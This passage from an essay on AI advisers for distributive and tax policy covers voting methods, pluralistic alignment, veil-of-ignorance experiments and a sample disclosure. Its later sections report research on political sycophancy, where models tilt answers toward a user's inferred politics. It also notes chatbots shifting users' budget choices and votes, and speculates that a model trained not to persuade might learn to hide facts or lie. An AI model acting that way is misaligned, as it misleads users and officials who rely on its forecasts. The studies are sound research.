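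Language models could play the delegates, but they may represent their theories badly. Chaki and colleagues had two models negotiate over three rounds about how to share intensive-care beds, medicines and nursing hours among eight patients. One model could consult texts on a particular ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or prioritarianism. The other had no framework, or had instructions to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need. The negotiated allocations sometimes met standards of fairness that neither model's own proposal did. But the models with a framework didn't consistently pursue its goal. These were older models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and the experiment tested resistance to prejudice more than bargaining between rival principles. For now, an adviser that wants to know how a utilitarian delegate would vote should add up the welfare each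 option would produce.

### Scoring the rankings

An adviser can avoid comparing scales by using only the order in which each rule ranks the options. Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed a simple way to do this for elections. With five options, each rule gives 4 points to its favourite, 3 to the next and so on down to 0, and options that tie share the points:

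| Rule | Growth | Targeted | Threshold | Worst-off first | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Headcount | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximin | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **9.5** | **14.5** | **10** | **10** | **6** |

Targeted wins easily, but the example was built to include a compromise. Each rule ranks a different policy first, and Targeted does reasonably well under all of them. Real choices may not include such a compromise. Without Targeted, Threshold would win with 9 points, against 8 each for Growth and Worst-off first, and group A would be left with 16.

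The scores also depend on options that nobody intends to choose. Worst-off first is half a point ahead of Growth in the table. If the adviser removes Equal, which has already failed the Pareto test, and rescores the remaining four, Growth leads by half a point instead.

Officials could exploit this to change the winner by adding four variants of Worst-off first. Each variant takes half a point more than the one before from each of groups A, B and C, and gives one point more to group D. The first gives 38.5 to the three poorer groups and 50 to group D, and the last gives 37 and 53. All four pass the Pareto test. Worst-off first is at least as good as every variant under each of the five rules, and adding them puts its score above Targeted's, at 28 to 26.5.

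Voting on pairs of options prevents this, since Targeted beats Worst-off first by 3 to 2 whatever else is on the list. But it is more vulnerable than Borda's method to counting related rules separately. Leximin and the squared shortfall both favour Worst-off first for much the same reasons as maximin. Adding them as two voters makes Worst-off first beat every other option by at least 4 to 3. Under Borda's method, Targeted would still win with those two additions, and would lose only if there were five. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that when AI systems combine several perspectives with equal weight, splitting one in two can likewise increase its influence although nobody's opinion has changed.

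Pairwise votes can also produce a cycle. If one rule ranks X above Y above Z, another ranks Y above Z above X, and a third ranks Z above X above Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 2 to 1.

Arrow's theorem explains why a better voting system can't remove all these faults. It shows that any method of combining rankings either makes one voter a dictator or breaks at least one of three modest conditions: the method always gives a consistent ranking, it puts X above Y if every voter does, and its ranking of X against Y depends only on how the voters rank those two. Borda's method breaks the third condition, and pairwise voting breaks the first. The theorem applies to methods that use rankings alone, so an adviser could escape it by also using how strongly each theory prefers one option to another, but it would then need a common scale for the theories.

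If the voters are people rather than formulas, they have interests and may also misreport their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this problem for AI systems trained on many people's preferences. In their model, nobody gains by lying if the system picks one participant at random and follows that person's wishes. But this would be a reckless way to set a national budget, since Equal would have a one-in-five chance of being chosen if each of the five rules had one supporter.

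They also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group can be harmed. In the table of five, suppose a group's harm under an option is the gap between its score there and its best score under any option. The largest harm under Targeted is 19 points, for group D. Growth has the next lowest maximum, 30 points for group A. Any limit of at least 19 but below 30 leaves only Targeted, and the argument is about a single number that most people can understand.

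### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Supporters of different theories often agree on what to do, so nobody has to combine the theories. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement in 1995. He noticed that judges who disagree about the foundations of law can still agree on how to decide a case, and that societies rely on such agreements to function.

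People who hold different distributive principles can support the same economic policy, such as school meals for poor children. A utilitarian can support the meals because they do more good than the same money would do for richer families, and a sufficientarian because no child should go hungry. A luck egalitarian can add that children didn't choose their parents. Even someone who thinks benefits should depend on desert can support them, because a six-year-old isn't to blame for being poor. An adviser could recommend the meals and give all these reasons without ranking them.

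Agreements of this kind can break down when a policy changes. If the government proposed to extend the meals to every child, the sufficientarian might lose interest, while an egalitarian who wanted all children to eat together would be more enthusiastic. An adviser should therefore record why each party supports a policy, so that it can tell when the agreement no longer holds. It should also be wary of agreement on words alone. Supporters of all five rules would say they want a "fair" tax system, but each would pick a different row of the table.

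### Presenting a range of answers

Developers face the same disagreement when they decide how a language model should answer contested questions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect people's differing values. It can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or give each answer as often as a given population does.

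Overton pluralism means presenting a range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the set of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. If asked whether to raise taxes on the rich, a model using this approach would explain why a utilitarian might favour it if the money does more good elsewhere, why a follower of Nozick would object, and what each side expects to happen to investment. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and if the model includes too many, it gives weak arguments the same standing as strong ones.

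In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 60 contested questions with 1,208 Americans. They grouped participants by which of each other's statements they agreed with, and counted a view as covered if the people who held it felt, on average, mostly represented by the model's answer. The models each covered only 35% to 41% of the views on average, and all eight answers together covered 69%. Models that covered more views also tended to seem more politically slanted to people in another study, but that pattern could be due to chance because the comparison included only seven models.

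Later models did well on an easier version of the task. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues, including taxes on the wealthy and the minimum wage. When GPT 5.4 wrote a short paragraph for each side and a sentence about the trade-off, its approval averaged 0.68 out of 1 among people on the more conservative side and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Its ordinary answers scored 0.60 and 0.72. People gave about 0.75 to answers that argued only for their own side, which was only slightly more than they gave the balanced answers.

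An answer with one paragraph for a policy and one against may win approval without being accurate, because two paragraphs may be too few for a distributive question. A utilitarian and an egalitarian can both support a wealth tax but disagree about how high it should be, and this format could hide their disagreement. A model may also narrow the range of views to please the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own belief.

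### Applying a principle on request

A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. From the table, it should recommend Worst-off first if told to use maximin and Threshold if told to use the headcount. Such a model suits a ministry that already has a principle. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow. A vague instruction such as "answer as a socialist" may also produce a stereotyped answer.

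Language models' political answers change a lot when they are instructed to take on a persona. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70 political statements to agree or disagree with. The models answered first without a persona and then as twelve personas, such as a moderate or hardline supporter of free markets. The instructions accounted for about 88% of the variation in the economic answers, and differences between models for less than 3%. The first figure was likely to be high because the personas were designed to cover most of the political range, but models that resisted the instructions would have lowered it, and few did.

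Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model can change its answers when given a principle without applying that principle faithfully. A model told to be prioritarian might just sound more sympathetic to the poor. The table of five wouldn't reveal this, since Targeted is the right answer whether γ is 0.5 or 5. Nagel's case of the family choosing between city and suburb would be a better test, because there the two values of γ lead to opposite advice. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar problem in tests on organisations' decisions. In one field, models were about equally accurate, although some followed the organisation's way of deciding much less closely than others.

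Training a model to favour one default principle can make it less able to apply others. Common methods reward preferred answers while penalising departures from the model's original behaviour. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(β × r), where r is how much more reward it earns than the alternative, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If a model initially picks each of two principles half the time and one earns only 0.1 more reward, the trained model picks that one 73% of the time when β is 10 and more than 99% of the time when β is 50.

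In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models managed this less often the longer they were trained, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the view they had been asked to take, and seldom because they refused. Extra training in recognising the matching answers restored much of the ability and largely preserved their preference for the side they had been trained to favour. Nobody has run this experiment with distributive principles, but a developer who trains a model towards one of them should check that it can still apply the others.

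### Matching a population

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses an American survey question about whether the federal government should spend more on education. Of the people surveyed, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said the government shouldn't do it. A model that matched these shares would give about one user in 25 the last answer, which is a strange way to advise anyone because the advice would depend on chance. It makes more sense for a model to report all four shares, or for a ministry to use them to predict how the public would react to a budget.

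Models from early 2025 were poor at such predictions. In *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a score of 0 means no better than assuming all answers are equally popular, and 100 means matching people perfectly. The best of 45 models scored 40.8. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree, but worsened them on divisive questions, which are the ones that matter here. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model directly for the share of people who hold each opinion worked better than having it answer as one individual at a time.

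Newer models do better when they have a survey to start from. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a question and asked how particular groups had answered. On opinion surveys, the models correctly predicted whether a group was above or below the national figure about 80% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model. On new questions, 3% to 4% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the real ones. Imam sells a competing model, which did about as well on the opinion surveys and worse on the new questions.

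Developers can also train a model to match survey results. Jo did this with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. On questions left out of training, its average error fell from 0.22 to 0.13, measured by how far its answers would have to move to match the survey's. The side effects were hard to predict. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

A model can estimate a whole population's views accurately and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two groups of equal size. Suppose 80% of poorer voters and 20% of richer voters support a tax, and a model reverses the figures. Its estimate of overall support, 50%, is exactly right, but a ministry that relied on the model would expect the opposition to come mostly from the poor.

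## Who should choose the principle, and what the adviser should disclose

Every way of handling disagreement about principles requires someone to make choices. Someone must choose the probabilities if an adviser weighs theories by how likely they are to be true, or the population if it matches a population's views. That could be the company that develops the AI system, the person using it, an elected government, the people the policy would affect, or the AI system itself.

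In practice the developer has the most influence, because few users name a principle and the developer sets the default used when they don't. Its claim to that power is weak, because nobody elected it and a company that pays taxes and employs many high earners has a stake in tax policy.

Although a citizen deciding how to vote is entitled to judge policies by their own principle, an official drafting a budget for millions of people is not. The official could also pick whichever principle supports the policy they already want.

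A government is the natural choice to set the principle for AI that advises its own ministries, because voters can remove it and it can publish its rule, as HM Treasury did with its formula for weighting incomes. It would be a poor choice to set the principle for everyone else's chatbots, because opposition voters would then get the governing party's values presented as analysis. Governments can also influence chatbots by buying them. In July 2025 the White House required contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI, and Stray and colleagues note that companies responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality.

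The affected public has the strongest claim to choose the principle, since it bears the costs. But children and foreigners usually can't vote, and a majority can use its power to take from everyone else. Two of the three workers did this in the simulation where they kept electing each other.

### A fair procedure instead of a true theory

Gabriel gives two reasons for looking for a fair procedure before a true moral theory. First, no existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth, because each either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Second, even someone who had found the true theory couldn't prove it to everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on people who reasonably reject them. Gabriel regards this as a possible route to domination.

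He considers three procedures. One is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons, and the best candidate is human rights. These rights give only limited guidance on taxes. Rights against violence have wide support but little bearing on a budget. Rights to food, housing and health care would rule out some budgets, but they have less support, and they don't settle how steeply tax rates should rise with income.

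Another way to choose the principle is to ask what people would choose from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel expects that people who didn't know their own wealth might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and so lean towards egalitarian or prioritarian principles. The last way is to hold a vote after public discussion. A vote adds legitimacy because people have then endorsed the principle, rather than only being told that it is justified.

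Somebody must choose the procedure too, and Gabriel accepts that questions about who votes, and how, could lead to a regress. A dispute over procedure is still easier to live with than a fight over theories, because people are more likely to accept losing a vote they consider fair than losing an argument about ultimate values. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices. Whoever chooses a default principle should therefore be able to change it.

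### Choosing an assistant's rule behind a veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that tested the veil with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three players were computer programs, although participants in four of the studies were led to believe they were playing with people. Positions in the group ranged from severely disadvantaged to very productive.

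Participants chose whether the assistant would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who were already doing well. Some chose before they knew their own position, and others afterwards.

In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing the rule for the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as among people who knew their position. If half of those who knew their position had chosen the rule, about 72% of those behind the veil would have. The odds were 2.2 times as high in a live version, in which 891 people moved a character around. In the first study they were 9.3 times as high, but that study was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6.

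The researchers then gave everyone a new position and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, among people who now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen the rule for the worst-off behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Of the people in this group who had chosen the rule for the most trees, only about three in ten kept it in either condition.

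Weidinger and colleagues think fairness drove the choices. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and less than 3% for political views. But people gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a rule they had picked for another reason.

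In one study, however, the veil had no significant effect when the researchers removed the descriptions and called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B", while still showing a chart of the outcomes. The study was small, at 235 people, so it may have missed a real effect. Words such as "most disadvantaged" may also have caused part of the effect seen when the descriptions were included.

The experiment is a long way from tax policy, because the assistant only added trees and nobody had to give up anything they already had. Participants couldn't choose a floor combined with a high average, the favourite of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups. The researchers call the rule for the worst-off prioritarian, but it includes no γ, so it can't show how large a loss to others people would accept. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers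 called the study "only a part of the puzzle" and said they would like to see it repeated with other uses of AI and in more regions and cultures. Their result is decent evidence that people choose more generously when they don't know their own position, but it doesn't show which of the five principles in the table to choose.

### The view from everywhere

People can't really forget who they are, however the experimenter words the question. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might not need to forget. It has no class, race, nationality or childhood and pays no taxes, but it has learned from text by people of every kind. Rawls removed identities to reach an impartial standpoint, while Neuman proposes combining them into what he calls a "view from everywhere".

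In the abstract, Neuman announces data comparing the judgements of people, models that have had only their first stage of training, and finished models. The paper doesn't include these data or any methods or results. It is a research proposal, so whether models have this impartial view remains open.

Neuman gives several good reasons to doubt it. Wealthy, educated and English-speaking people write far more of the training text than others do. A model that recommends helping the poor might be reasoning impartially, averaging its sources, repeating the outlook of universities and newspapers, or using phrases that its developer rewarded, and any of these could produce the same paragraph.

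Impartiality also requires more than having no stake in a decision, since a judge with no money in a case can still be prejudiced. The language models that predicted the effects of economic policies had nothing to gain, yet most of them were more accurate when the evidence favoured government intervention.

The tests Neuman proposes are better than the thesis. One describes invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, so that a model can't rely on what it has learned about real ones. Another makes a historically dominant group the poorest. A third varies what the model is told about its chances of being each person. With the table of five, a researcher could tell a model that it has an equal chance of belonging to each group, and then repeat the test without giving the odds. Equal odds favour Growth on Harsanyi's reasoning, while unknown odds favour Worst-off first on Rawls's. A model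 that gave the same answer both times would not be responding to the veil.

Even a model that passed would have no authority to decide. Neuman limits it to an advisory role and says that asking a model what a community thinks, instead of asking the community, is like ventriloquism.

### How far a chatbot can move people

The choice of principle matters more because some people already seek political advice from chatbots. Before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote and one in seven were open to it, according to Erikson (2026) in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use a chatbot this way before the parliamentary election of October 2025.

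In an experiment published in 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's politics affect how people divide a budget. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They discussed their plans with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot and could then revise them. Those who talked to a partisan chatbot moved money towards its side's priorities, even when its politics were the opposite of their own. People who knew more about AI tended to move slightly less. The researchers had made these chatbots deliberately partisan, so an ordinary model's milder leaning would probably have a smaller effect. They did not check whether the changes lasted.

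Models can also shift opinions when nobody intends it. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter and colleagues, whose only instructions to several models were to discuss politics and include their own thoughts. People of all political leanings became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

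Stray doesn't think a shift proves bias, because good arguments ought to change minds. A developer could train a model to have no effect on anyone's vote, but the model might then learn to hide facts or lie whenever the truth was persuasive. Someone who learns from a chatbot that a tax cut goes mostly to the rich may reasonably change their mind about it. The problem is when the chatbot also tells them the cut is bad, as if that followed from the figures.

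### Telling users what they want to hear

A model that adapted to each user would avoid pushing everyone in one direction, but it would shift its answers towards what each user seems to think, which researchers call sycophancy. Egorov and Sonin show why this harms even users who expect it. Suppose a chatbot adds 20,000 jobs to its forecast for anyone who seems to like tax cuts. A user who knows this can subtract them. But if the chatbot also gives such users almost the same answer whether the true forecast is 10,000 jobs or 50,000, they can't work out which it is by subtracting.

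*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 political dilemmas. Each model read a short factual scenario, such as one about a city where pay rose and businesses left after a minimum wage increase, and gave its opinion. Some runs added a political profile of the user, and others added a passage in which the user argued for one side. Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

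All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with the user's profile, although the user had expressed no view. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but the models most affected by profiles tended to be the least affected by opinions. Kimi K2.5 shifted by up to 9 points for right-leaning profiles but moved away from users' stated opinions, so a test that used only stated opinions would have missed its sycophancy.

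The judges also recorded how often an answer ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one. Two models show how different the triggers can be:

| Model and topic | No information about the user | User's political profile | User's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, economy | 11% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, welfare | 19% | 52% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, economy | 13% | 11% | 54% |
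| Llama 3.3 70B, welfare | 30% | 28% | 73% |

The economy questions are more relevant here because they include taxes, the minimum wage and welfare spending. The welfare questions cover health care, education and family leave, but also immigration and criminal justice.

These rates are probably higher than a ministry would see. The prompt asked for an opinion and told the model it was writing for a user with this background, which invites some tailoring. The profiles also revealed a lot about the user, including party loyalty. And the judges' scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.63 on a sample of 100 answers). On the other hand, Fu and colleagues tested single answers, and a model might shift further toward the user's view in a long conversation.

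Giving a model a political identity of its own changed its initial position but hardly changed how far a user could move it. A ministry that writes a distributive principle into a model's instructions should therefore not assume that the model will keep to that principle when an official argues against it.

An AI adviser can legitimately adapt some of its answers to the user. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that when a voter changed their position on a single policy, the chance that a model recommended a particular party moved by 50 to 98 percentage points, while details such as gender or region moved it by 0.5 to 7. A voter who asks which party fits their views wants the answer to depend on their policy positions. Likewise, an adviser should change its recommendation, but not its forecast, when the user names a different principle. An official can check whether the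 forecast stays the same by asking for the effects of a tax twice, once with a strong opinion attached and once without, and comparing the numbers.

### What developers' rules require

Developers publish rules for how their models should handle political questions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to pursue no agenda of their own, describe significant views fairly, and present the strongest case for a position on request. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, so a ministry relying on these rules should check the current wording. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares the model's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It asks for balanced information and neutral terms on contested questions, but rejects false balance where the evidence is clear. It also says the model should generally not volunteer its own opinion on divisive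 issues.

A model following either document would answer a citizen's question about a wealth tax by reporting the evidence on revenue, explaining the main arguments and letting the user decide. That is reasonable for a chatbot that talks to people of all parties.

These rules help less when an official asks for a recommendation, because the model then has to rank the options. Neither company's rules, in these versions, set an η, a γ or a threshold. Anthropic's constitution lists fairness, the safety of vulnerable groups and the benefits of innovation among the things to weigh, but doesn't rank them. A model can also follow the rules and still favour a principle through what it reports. For example, an answer that gives a tax's effect on growth but omits its effect on the poorest tenth will steer the reader without stating an opinion.

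### Can a recommendation be neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it. Stray's proposal, which he calls maximum equal approval, is one way to do so. On a controversial question, the model should choose, from the answers both sides approve of equally, the one they approve of most.

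Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 issues. Their balanced answer, with a paragraph for each side, came closest to that standard on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 out of 1 with both sides. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side, apparently because they objected to including the other side at all. Some participants also complained that answers applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, which an economic adviser can hardly avoid.

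None of this shows that a recommendation can pass. Suppose half the public supports Growth, half supports Worst-off first, and approval is as shown in the table below. The figures are invented, but the first, second and fourth rows are close to the study's averages for one-sided and balanced answers.

| Answer | Approval from supporters of Growth | Approval from supporters of Worst-off first |
|---|---|---|
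| Recommends Growth | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Recommends Worst-off first | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Recommends Targeted | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Explains both sides and recommends nothing | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Targeted gets equal approval from both sides, but it fails the test because both prefer an answer with no recommendation. A ranking of policies can pass only if neither side would rather have a balanced essay, which will be rare on a divisive tax question. If the ministry insists on a recommendation, the test can be limited to the first three rows, and Targeted passes. That makes it the most acceptable compromise, but equal approval is not evidence that it is the best policy.

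A conditional ranking has a better chance. The adviser could report that Growth is best for total wellbeing and Worst-off first is best for the poorest group, and leave the choice between those aims to the user. Both sides could agree with everything it says. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would approve of it as much as a balanced essay.

The test itself also includes a distributive principle, maximin, applied to approval instead of wellbeing. If raising one side's approval always lowers the other's, the less satisfied side is as satisfied as it can be when both sides approve equally. In the study this principle made little difference, because the balanced answer also had the highest total approval on average. Stray and colleagues want the public to have some widely used models that both sides trust, but they don't want every AI to be neutral in this sense.

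### A sample disclosure

An adviser that can't be neutral can still be open about what its recommendation depends on. Suppose that a finance ministry is considering a higher top rate of income tax, with the revenue going to poorer households as a tax credit. The minister has asked for the option with the highest total wellbeing, using an η of 1.3. The forecast covers four groups of equal size, and the weights compare each household with one on £30,000:

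| Household income | Average change per year | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | +£900 | 2.46 | +£2,216 |
| £25,000 | +£300 | 1.27 | +£380 |
| £40,000 | −£200 | 0.69 | −£138 |
| £80,000 | −£1,400 | 0.28 | −£391 |

In money, the reform loses £400 for every four households, because some people work less and the credit costs something to run. With the weights, it gains £2,067. The credit also replaces a heating grant, and one in twenty of the poorest households would lose £430 because they get the grant but don't qualify for the credit. The adviser's disclosure could look like this:

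| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Adopt the reform |
| Principle | Highest total wellbeing, chosen by the finance minister |
| Parameters | η of 1.3, with no extra priority for the worse off (γ of 0) |
| Losers | Households on £40,000 (£200 a year on average), households on £80,000 (£1,400 on average), and one in twenty households on £15,000 (£430) |
| Parameter that would reverse the advice | An η below about 0.2 |
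| Forecast that would reverse the advice | The two poorer groups receive less than about a fifth of the expected gains |
| Principles that would reverse the advice | Maximin, unless the government compensates the poorest losers; any view on which people are entitled to the income that the tax would take |
| Left out | Effects on people not yet born; differences in need between households with the same income |
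| Information about the user | The minister's choice of principle and η, and nothing about party or opinions |

An adviser would be most tempted to shorten the row on losers. The poorest group gains £900 on average, so a summary by income group would not show the households in it that lose. The minister could respond by keeping the heating grant for those households, which would also remove the objection from maximin.

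Disclosure lets the minister reject the principle, but it can't show whether the model skewed the forecast, so someone still has to compare the forecast with an independent one. A citizen asking the same question on a phone won't read nine rows. Two sentences would be enough to tell them that the reform is worth it if an extra pound matters more to a poorer household than to a richer one, and that about one in twenty of the poorest households would lose £430 a year.
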